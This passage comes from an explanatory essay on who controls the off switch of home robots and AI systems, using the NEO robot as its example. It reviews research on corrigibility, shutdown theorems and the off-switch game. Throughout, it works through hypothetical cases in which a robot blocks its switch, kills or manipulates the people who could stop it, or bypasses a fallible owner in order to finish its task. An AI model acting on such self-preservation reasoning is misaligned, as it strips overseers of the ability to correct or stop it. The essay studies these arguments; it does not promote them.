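# Who controls the off switch of advanced robots and AI systems, and whether that control sets their purposes

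## What an off switch is, and the two questions it raises

An off switch is any means by which a person can stop a machine. On a lamp or a drill, it is a part that someone presses. On a robot or an AI system, it may also be a spoken command, a setting in an app, a signal sent over the internet, or a company's decision to stop running software the machine depends on. Several people may be able to stop the same machine, so the first question is who they are. Stopping a machine is also different from deciding what it tries to do, so the second question is whether the people who can stop it also set its purposes, as people tend to assume.

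NEO is a convenient machine to check them on. It is a humanoid robot for the home, 5 feet 6 inches tall and 66 pounds, which the company 1X put on sale in October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's announcement, gave a price of $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with the first deliveries due in 2026. Owners give the robot its chores by voice or through an app. A large language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) handles conversation, while the company's own model, Redwood, handles the chores, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. If NEO does not know a chore, a 1X employee can guide it remotely. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, noted that it still needs help.

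Suppose NEO is about to put a wool jumper into a hot wash. The person standing beside it could tell it to stop, or press a button if there is one. The owner could stop it from work using the app, which also lets owners steer the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. 1X might stop it over the connection that carries software updates and remote guidance. The company that runs the AI model could cut off the service. 1X also runs Redwood, NEO's model, but another robot could depend on another firm's model. A government could order any of them to act.

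The announcement gives NEO's noise level and lifting strength but no way to switch it off. Other makers do explain how to switch off their robots. Letianpai's *Rux Robot FAQ* gives the owner of its small robot three methods: say "Hi Rux, shut down", choose "Power off" in the settings, or press and hold the reset hole under the charging port for ten seconds. The spoken command works only if the robot's software recognizes it and carries it out, and the same is presumably true of the settings menu. The reset hole is for forcing a shutdown. Fourier's *After Operation Completion*, a page of operating instructions for a robot that can stand and fall over, distinguishes between a button that pauses movement, the procedure for powering off, and an emergency stop, which is a control that brings a physical machine quickly to a safe state. Fourier tells the operator to press the emergency stop when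 the robot moves abnormally, leaks current or is about to fall.

### Control and authority

Control of the switch is the practical ability to stop a machine, and shutdown authority is the recognised right to order a stop. A person can have one without the other. A burglar who finds the button has control but no authority. If an owner is away from home and her phone loses its signal, she still has the right to stop the machine but can't do so until she gets back.

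SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on NEO, explains that an employee of 1X, the robot's maker, cannot connect to it at will. The owner has to schedule the session and then let the employee in by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour for as long as the connection lasts. This gives the owner authority over the connection, but 1X supplies the software, so that authority probably depends on the company continuing to respect it.

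The off switch raises two questions: who holds it, meaning both who is able to stop the machine and who is allowed to, and whether holding it also decides the machine's purposes. NEO gives some reason to treat these questions separately. At an early press trial described by SMARTmania, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all the robot's movements, including a trip to the fridge for a bottle of water that took over a minute. The robot was pursuing the pilot's aims, and the off switch played no part in setting them. Owners also can't have NEO cook at all at first, and that limit isn't set through the off switch either.

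### Goals and purposes

The second question requires a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A machine pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. People have both kinds. If a woman sets her alarm to catch the early train to see her sister, seeing her sister is her final goal, and waking up early and catching the train are instrumental goals. If her sister cancels, she no longer has a reason to do either.

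A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the machine prefers. A traveller might give 10 to arriving by the direct train, 6 to arriving by a slower one, and 0 to spending the night at the station. Expected utility is the average of an action's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the railway cancels the direct train half the time, too late for anyone to catch the slower one. Waiting for the direct train then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the slower train, which always runs, is the better choice at 6. If cancellations fall to 30%, waiting has an expected utility of 7 and becomes the better choice. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility, or adding 3 to each, would not change any of these choices.

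Much of the mathematics of off switches concerns agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility, whether or not they feel anything. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, says that readers who object to describing machines as "wanting" things can read "wants" as "acts like it wants", just as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero acts like it wants to checkmate its opponent.

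The word "purpose" has three senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean what a designer built a machine to do. It can also mean the goal that the machine's behaviour serves, whatever the designer intended. Finally, it can mean an end of a being's own, one that it has set itself or cares about, as when a person takes up the violin because she loves the sound.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses different symbols for the intended goal and the actual one: the programmers meant the machine to maximise a utility function U\*, but it maximises U. The paper also describes a case from 2002 in which the intended and actual goals differed. The researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a method that breeds designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit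 board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The intended purpose was a circuit that oscillates, but the evolved design met the easier goal of having an oscillating signal at the output, whatever its source, though hardly anyone would say the circuit had a purpose of its own.

Even careful writers use the phrase "purpose of its own" loosely. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a safe machine should have "no purpose of its own" and should maximise the realisation of human values. Such a machine would still have a goal in the sense that its behaviour serves one, so Russell seems to mean that it should have no goal apart from people's. Assigning a machine a utility function does not settle whether it could have ends that matter to it, as the violin matters to a violinist.

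### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, mentioned the off switch in passing in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* The BBC broadcast it on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing Digital Archive's entry for his typescript, *Can digital computers think?* (1951). He said that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that people would then feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not argue that the switch would work or that it would fail. He put the remark among what he called the irrational arguments, the reasons why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine.

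Another passage in the talk bears more directly on purposes. Turing granted that a machine can only do what people order it to do. But people who give it an order need not know what they are doing, or what will follow, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. (He also hoped that nobody would put great effort into building machines in human shape, which he expected to have something of the unpleasantness of artificial flowers.)

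Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), considered machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with after starting them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that anyone who uses such a machine "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose they really desire and not just a "colorful imitation" of it. Most later writers start from this warning.

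In the middle of the sentence, Wiener gives the reason that the action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. Russell's article replaces this reason with an ellipsis, which makes the sentence sound like a warning about machines that have no off switch or that resist people's attempts to use it. Wiener had a more ordinary worry, that with a machine this fast "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the owners of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its off switch works, but the owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

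Wiener's warning connects the two questions because it implies that the weaker the switch, the more depends on the purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that one machine in 100 has a wrong purpose, and that its owners notice and stop it in time in nine cases out of ten. Then one machine in 1,000 does damage. If the owners stop it in time in only half of cases, five in 1,000 do damage, and designers must cut wrong purposes to one machine in 500 to get back to one in 1,000. A good switch limits the damage from bad purposes but does not correct them. The factory owner can stop the line, for example, but that does not give the program the number of bottles customers will buy.

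Wiener also doubted that authority over an intelligent agent would settle whose wishes prevail. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he argued, must often have dominated the actions of his duller Roman master. The comparison is suggestive, but it assumes an agent with purposes of its own, which the slave had before anyone enslaved him. The learning machines Wiener knew were draughts (checkers) programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but their behaviour served the goal of winning because people had chosen it.

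### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

In the invented numbers above, the purpose and the switch are independent. Wiener's machines are too quick for their owners, but they don't interfere with the switch. Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, were concerned with a machine whose wrong purpose gives it a reason to interfere, so that its owners would fail to stop it in exactly the cases where stopping it mattered. Thornley contrasts MuZero with a hypothetical agent that has a goal, knows about its off switch and can disable it. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. For the hypothetical agent, it also depends on the agent's goal.

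Corrigibility is the disposition that such a machine would need: to accept, and not undermine, correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares and colleagues set four conditions, as a minimum:

1. The machine tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
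4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so that any new agent it builds must be corrigible as well.

It is easy to program a simple machine to stop at the press of a button. "Corrigibility" argues that problems arise when a machine is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other machines that have no button. The paper seeks a machine with no incentive to resist, rather than one held back by stronger restraints. It notes that nobody would respond to a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Corrigibility is therefore a matter of the machine's goals as much as of its switch.

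The shutdown problem is narrower. Thornley defines it as the problem of designing agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. The second condition covers causing a press because an agent that preferred to be off might misbehave until someone pressed the button. The third is needed because a machine that did nothing would meet the first two, and because, as Thornley points out, if only useless machines shut down reliably, developers may choose to build useful ones that do not.

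*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) proposes three changes to this list. It replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the requirement to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because a machine about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The last change seems right for such catastrophes but less safe as a general rule, since it lets the machine judge when to bring about its own shutdown.

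Neither definition specifies whose order counts. Soares and colleagues call the people at the switch "the programmers". Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, concedes that this is false, and sets the matter aside. If NEO's owner tells it to carry on and 1X tells it to stop, even a perfectly corrigible robot needs a way to determine which of them is its principal, the person or body whose instructions it is meant to follow.

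There are five main views on how the off switch relates to a machine's purpose. The first is that a machine with a fixed goal will protect itself from the switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Russell argues that a machine unsure of its goal will leave the switch to people, because a person reaching for it is evidence that the machine is making a mistake. A third view is that designers should balance the machine's utilities so that it has no incentive to cause or prevent shutdown. Others hold that accepting shutdown should itself be the goal, ahead of any task. The fifth view is that a switch can control what a machine does without setting its purposes, just as a parent can send a child to bed without making the child want to sleep.

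## The view that a machine with a fixed goal will protect itself from the switch

On the first view, a machine's purpose matters more than who holds its off switch. Almost any fixed goal gives the machine a reason to avoid being switched off, so whoever holds the switch controls the machine only until it can disable or get around the switch.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and seize resources unless its designers take special precautions. He argued that it will do this even if nobody programs it to. On the page where he posted the paper, *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls these behaviours drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

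Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play while it is off, so being switched off scores very low on its utility function, and it acts to prevent this even if it feels no fear. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) considers a roboticist who tells nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" If he keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop him permanently, even by killing him, because a simple chess utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

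The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have wise or kind aims. He also argued for instrumental convergence, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is one of these goals, since an agent that places no value on its own survival would still often need to survive to get what it does value.

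Russell accepts the argument for machines that are sure of their goal. He argues in Scientific American that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, simply because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is "dead". He dismisses the reply that we can just switch such machines off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

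### The arithmetic of blocking the switch

Suppose that the finished task is worth 100 to the robot and shutdown is worth 0. There is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it finishes. Blocking the switch always works, and costs 1 in time and effort. The robot's two options are then worth:

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80
- Block the switch: 100 − 1 = 99

A robot that maximises expected utility blocks the switch. It would do so as long as blocking lowered its utility by less than 20, which is the 20% chance of shutdown multiplied by the task's value of 100. At the original loss of 1, it would block the switch whenever the chance of shutdown was above 1%. The calculation is the same whether the 100 is the value of fetching a cup of coffee or curing cancer, so people who hold this view take little comfort from a machine having a harmless or even admirable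 goal.

The result depends on how capable the robot is. If its attempt to block the switch works only 70% of the time, and the owner switches it off whenever the attempt fails, blocking is worth 0.7 × 100 − 1 = 69, and the robot leaves the switch alone. Blocking becomes better once its chance of success passes 81%. The robot's goal is the same above and below that threshold, so an owner whose robot has always obeyed the switch can't tell from this alone whether a more capable version would.

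The robot's best choice also depends on what happens after the shutdown. If the owner only plans to pause the robot, and the delayed task will still be worth 96, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 96 = 99.2, slightly more than the 99 from blocking it. But if the owner plans to switch the robot off and give it a different goal, nobody will finish the original task, so leaving the switch alone is worth only 80. Omohundro similarly argues in his talk that machines will want to preserve their utility functions, because a changed utility function would lead them to act against their present goals. On this view, the switch is least dependable when people want to use it to change the machine's purpose.

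All of this assumes that the robot's reasoning extends to its switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so it makes no sense to imagine the program disabling a plug to win. That seems right about ordinary chess programs, and it is why MuZero poses no shutdown problem. The objection is weaker against Omohundro, whose definition covers systems that act in the world, and weaker still for a household robot that has to plan around people, doors and its own battery.

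### One goal or a whole set

The coffee robot cares only about coffee. Thorstad objects that the argument moves from a claim about goals to a claim about agents. Self-preservation may well help with one of an agent's goals, but the agent may have other goals that self-preservation would harm, such as respecting people's preferences. Thorstad (2026) uses himself as an example in a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

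If the robot in the example gives −30 to overriding a person who wants it to stop, blocking the switch is worth 100 − 1 − 30 = 69, and the robot leaves it alone. So the argument from instrumental convergence needs a premise about what other goals the machine has and how much weight each one has. Neither Omohundro's chess robot nor Russell's coffee robot supplies that premise, since in each case the author stipulates that other goals have zero weight.

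Thorstad adds that people usually raise the shutdown problem to answer the objection that we could simply turn off an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. A general tendency to avoid shutdown does not answer this objection unless it persists when the machine's own actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as final. But such a catastrophe would badly set back many of the goals a machine might have. For example, a robot built to bring its owner coffee could not do so if humans were extinct.

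A defender of this view could accept all of this and still worry about the switch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a machine that truly values human welfare has no reason to destroy people, but may still have a reason to manage the few who can stop it. If ten people out of ten million can order a shutdown, a machine that adds up everyone's welfare loses only about a millionth of the total by manipulating those ten, even if it ruins their lives. People would keep the formal authority to shut the machine down, but the machine would control the switch.

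This shows that a designer can make a machine care about welfare without making it respect orders. But Clark's calculation holds only if the goal adds up welfare person by person, the harm stays with the people the machine manipulates, and the machine sees no value in being open to correction. Clark concedes that the last condition is the most vulnerable. A machine that expects people to catch its mistakes loses something by evading correction, and that loss does not shrink as the population grows. The penalty of 30 in the example is also for overriding a person, regardless of the effect on anyone's welfare, so Clark's argument doesn't apply to a machine with that kind of penalty.

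### Thornley's theorem

The arithmetic so far applies to machines that maximise expected utility. Thornley proves a similar result from weaker assumptions. His agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. The choice affects only the probability of a press, which is lowest if the agent tries to prevent one and highest if it tries to cause one. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once.

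The theorem states that an agent that prefers what it expects to follow from staying on will reliably try to prevent the press, and that an agent that prefers what it expects to follow from being off will reliably try to cause it. It holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
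3. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. It thinks at least one step ahead, and values its present options by what it predicts it would then choose or get.
6. It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

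Under the fourth and sixth conditions, the agent values all routes to a press equally, and it values all routes to no press equally. The three options then differ only in how likely they make a press, and under the third condition the agent chooses the one most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. He imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer when runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and four in a long one, it must prefer five in the long run to three in the short one. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most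 one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs and must have one in at least 30. The proof assumes that the agent can rank any two prospects, even if it ranks them exactly equal. Thornley's proposed remedy, which belongs to a later view, gives up that assumption.

Blocking a button usually takes resources, but according to Thornley's third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to keep itself running. Suppose the fact-finder could either discover 50 facts now and then be shut down, or spend its first step preventing the shutdown, discover nothing, and find 101 facts in the next step. If it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts later to 50 now, it will give up the 50. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

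Thorstad accepts the first theorem as mathematics but denies that it describes the case people worry about, because nobody has asked Thornley's agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. The theorem covers only the first kind of preference.

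When Thorstad adds a request to the model, two things change, starting with the agent's beliefs. A person who asks a machine to stop has probably seen something wrong, so the request is evidence that carrying on will do harm. Suppose the robot in the example has received such a request, and that it assigns −900 to finishing the task if doing so causes serious harm. If q is the probability of harm, blocking the switch is now worth (1 − q) × 100 − q × 900 − 1, or 99 − 1,000q, and shutting down is worth 0. Once the request raises q above about 10%, the robot does better to shut down, even though its goal and its ability to block the switch are the same as before.

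The second change is to the agent's preferences. An agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it manipulated a button after someone told it to stop, even if everything that happens afterward is the same. That preference violates the sixth condition, so the theorem does not apply to the agent.

Thornley anticipated the second point, arguing that developers could try to train an agent to dislike interfering with its button, but that nobody at present could be confident that the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent penalised for blocking a person's path to the button might learn to avoid only that, and might still use misleading arguments, a decoy button or a copy of itself without a button. The dislike might also be too weak. The robot that gives −30 to overriding a person leaves the switch alone when the task is worth 100. If it finds an opportunity worth 1,000, leaving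 the switch alone is worth 800 and blocking it is worth 1,000 − 1 − 30 = 969, so the robot blocks the switch even though its dislike of doing so held throughout training.

Thorstad answers that an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want without being so indifferent to them that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which does not always obey him but will not eat him. He also says that developers need to train an aversion to doing this only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, which the argument was supposed to show.

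Thornley wants assurance that a machine will shut down, and he lacks it as long as nobody can rule out that the machine will fail to do so. Thorstad wants a positive reason to expect a catastrophe, which that possibility alone does not provide. An engineer deciding whether to rely on a switch should probably side with Thornley, since people ordinarily expect the maker of a safety device to show that it works. Someone estimating how likely a disaster is has more reason to side with Thorstad.

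### Goals learned in training

Thornley's theorems start from an agent's preferences and do not establish which preferences a real machine will have. Another line of work tries to fill this gap by counting possible reward functions. Thorstad's companion paper describes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that collect rewards as they move between states. In one example, the agent can enter either of two rooms, where it can move around, or a shutdown state, where it stays permanently. For any assignment of rewards to these states, entering a room is the best choice under most of the possible rearrangements, because the rooms contain more states that could receive a high reward. Turner and colleagues concluded that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

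Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing except, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either most agents would go, in which case the danger is easy to avoid, or a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do. This is a strong objection to arguing from the number of states. It doesn't affect the coffee robot example, where the goal is given and the argument doesn't depend on counting.

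Developers also do not pick a machine's goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit this training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

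Krakovna and Kramar, of DeepMind, then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. The new states may look much like the old ones, as they do when the coin moves in CoinRun, but the goals that fit the agent's training can assign them any values. Under one such goal, shutdown might earn 10 once, while another state earns 4 on each visit, and all the visits together count as two after discounting for delay. Carrying on is then worth 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, the new goal fits the training just as well, but carrying on is worth 20 and shutdown only 4, so the agent carries on.

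Every state that the agent can keep returning to allows another swap of this kind. With n such states, at least n goals favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours accepting it. If all the goals that fit are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of about n/(n + 1), which is 50% for one such state and 99% for 99. The proof assumes that the agent cares enough about later rewards for repeat visits to a state to count as more than one visit. It also assumes that no reward is negative, because an agent that expected only losses from staying on would have a reason to accept shutdown.

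Thorstad objects to the assumption that the goals are equally likely. He asks the reader to imagine finding an unattended albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away, but the number of options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away. Even if you have never seen an albino snake, you can apply what you have learned about theft and about snakes. He argues that trained AI systems also learn features of situations and apply them to new ones, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may well honour them in new situations.

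Thorstad seems right that the argument depends mostly on this assumption, and Krakovna and Kramar list it among the simplifications they want others to test. CoinRun partly supports both sides. Training did not settle which goal the agent learned, and it learned the wrong one, but that goal was close to the right one rather than a random draw from all the goals that fit. For the off switch, the question is whether "finish the task" is similarly close to "finish the task unless someone tells you to stop". If developers rarely interrupt a machine during training, the two goals produce nearly the same behaviour there, and we cannot tell from arguments about snakes which one it has learned. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training would probably help.

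### How strong the pull is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis on its own terms by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or offer more choices later, but he finds no bias towards survival. In a passage that Clark quotes, Gallow concludes that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. It might, for example, want the house to be quiet, and the house can be just as quiet when the agent is off.

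Clark replies that the argument never needed random desires. If a goal requires the machine to keep working for some time, then shutting it down early makes the goal less likely to succeed, whatever share of possible goals are like this. That answers Gallow in the case of robots, since people buy them to do jobs and most jobs take time. Omohundro (2016) makes much the same point more bluntly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writing that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding why a chess robot should try to stay on. But Clark also concedes that this kind of argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and so doesn't amount to a prediction. In the worked example, it shows that the robot loses something by being switched off, but not whether it loses 20 or a hundredth of that, or what else it cares about.

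Few of the critics would dispute the arithmetic behind this view. Its holders still have to show that the machines people actually build will have settled goals that give the task more weight than an order to stop, even when the order comes with an urgent reason. Omohundro and Russell assume such goals for their robots, and the theorems do not show that trained machines will have them.

Their critics also have a premise to establish. Thorstad's objections depend on the machine caring enough about people's wishes to treat a request as a reason, and he points to the moral understanding that language models already display. But a machine can understand a wish without giving it much weight, and it would have to keep giving that wish enough weight when it encountered stakes or ways of evading the switch that nobody thought to include in training. Experiments in which researchers tell current models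 to stop offer some evidence on both premises, but they mostly involve small tasks and models that could not have kept themselves running for long.

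## The view that a machine unsure of its goal will leave the switch to people

The coffee robot of the previous section treats the 0.2 chance that its owner will shut it down as a hazard, much like a power cut. It learns nothing from a shutdown about whether the coffee was worth fetching. On the second view, designers can remove the conflict by building a robot that aims at whatever a particular person wants but is unsure what that is. When that person reaches for the switch, the robot learns something about its own goal, so it has a reason to keep the switch working.

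*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), put this idea in mathematical form. Russell, whose Scientific American article appeared the same year, was one of its four authors. The model is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), lists the principles behind such games: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The robot's purpose, to serve the person at the switch, is therefore set by its designers rather than by her. The robot learns from her choice at the switch what serving her involves.

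### How the game works

Suppose that NEO is tidying the kitchen and is about to throw away a pile of old papers. The game then runs as follows:

1. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the owner, or switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait.
2. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. If the action happens, it is worth U to her, and the robot's score is the same U. If the robot ends up off, both score 0.

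The owner knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when U is above 0 and stops it when U is below 0. The value of waiting, compared with the best the robot could do alone, is then:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

U is what the action is worth to the owner, with a switched-off robot counted as 0. E is the expected value, the average over the robot's probabilities, and max picks the larger of two numbers. In the first term, max is inside the average because the owner chooses separately for each possible value of U. In the second term, it is outside because a robot acting alone has to make one choice for all of them, by comparing the average value of acting with 0.

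Say there is a 0.6 chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth +10, and a 0.4 chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −10. The robot's options are worth:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for an owner who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting gains 4 more than acting, and the whole gain comes from the cases in which the owner saves her papers. The gain can never be negative with an owner like this, because she picks the better outcome whatever the value of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The robot also meets the shutdown problem's requirement that it have no reason to switch itself off.

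A robot certain of its goal gains nothing by asking its owner first. If it is sure that the papers are rubbish, it scores 10 whether it acts or asks. If it is sure that the owner needs them, it scores 0 whether it switches itself off or asks. If there is any chance that she will choose wrongly, the robot expects to score higher by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is a best choice for such a robot only if the person is perfectly rational.

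Uncertainty isn't enough by itself either, because the robot also has to treat the owner's decision as depending on U. If it expected her to switch it off at random half the time, whatever the papers were, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, while acting immediately would be worth 2, so it would do better to act. The coffee robot also treats being switched off as unrelated to U, and it is sure of its goal.

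The result applies only to machines that people build in this way. Within that limit, it has persuaded some people who worry about the switch and some who don't. Clark exempts such machines from his argument about manipulation if they model people correctly, and Thorstad lists the game among the formal results that count against the claim that shutdown is difficult.

### People who make mistakes

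Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor, so pressing the button would be very weak evidence of how well the car was driving.

Suppose that NEO's owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever choice is right. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. Acting is still worth 2, so the robot stops deferring to her once e exceeds 0.4, which is also its own chance of being wrong about the papers. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans towards acting, it defers only to people who err less often than it would. If it becomes 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, it will bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

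People tend to take more care when more is at stake, and the model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allows for this. In it, the probability that the person lets the robot act is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where exp is the exponential function and a higher β means a less rational person. If β is 5, she chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when 10 is at stake and about 45% of the time when only 1 is. At odds of 0.6 to 0.4, the robot would ask her about the higher-stakes decision and make the lower-stakes one itself, which is roughly what most people would want from a household robot.

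Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that this curve and the bell-shaped beliefs that go with it are often unnatural assumptions. They work out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. That choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the person chooses rightly in each of the two cases.

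The owner's two kinds of mistake affect the robot's choice differently. If she wrongly stops good actions with probability s and wrongly allows bad ones with probability t, waiting is worth 6(1 − s) − 4t. If she only ever errs by allowing bad actions, waiting is worth at least 2, so the robot never has a reason to bypass her. It does have a reason if she only errs by stopping good actions and s is above two-thirds. A robot like this would therefore learn to bypass a nervous owner who hits the switch at the least doubt, even though a safety engineer might well prefer such an owner.

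Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues model an erring person as someone who minimises her own utility, which nobody does. In their version, the person first tells the robot which options she prefers, and the robot learns what she values from this. They prove that the robot will stay under the supervision of a rational person, but that it can stay under the supervision of a person of limited rationality only if it tracks its uncertainty about her. An ordinary neural network that turns her stated preferences into a single best guess does not track this uncertainty.

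Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some apparent mistakes are not mistakes. Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly ask a person which of two answers is better, without letting her say that she can't compare them. She may then pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine that learns from her choices will model her as irrational. In the terms of the example, the training method has raised e even though the owner has made no mistake.

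Designers can't solve these problems just by making the robot less sure of itself. Suppose the papers are 99% likely to be rubbish, but the designers have made the robot treat the odds as even. It will then wait for an owner who is wrong 20% of the time. Waiting is really worth 0.99 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.9, while acting would be worth 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

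### What happens as the robot learns

The game lasts for one decision, but a household robot would make thousands and learn about its owner from each. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at every step, works out from the orders so far what the person values, and then decides whether to obey. They prove that the best such robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it can do better than a blindly obedient robot by sometimes disobeying.

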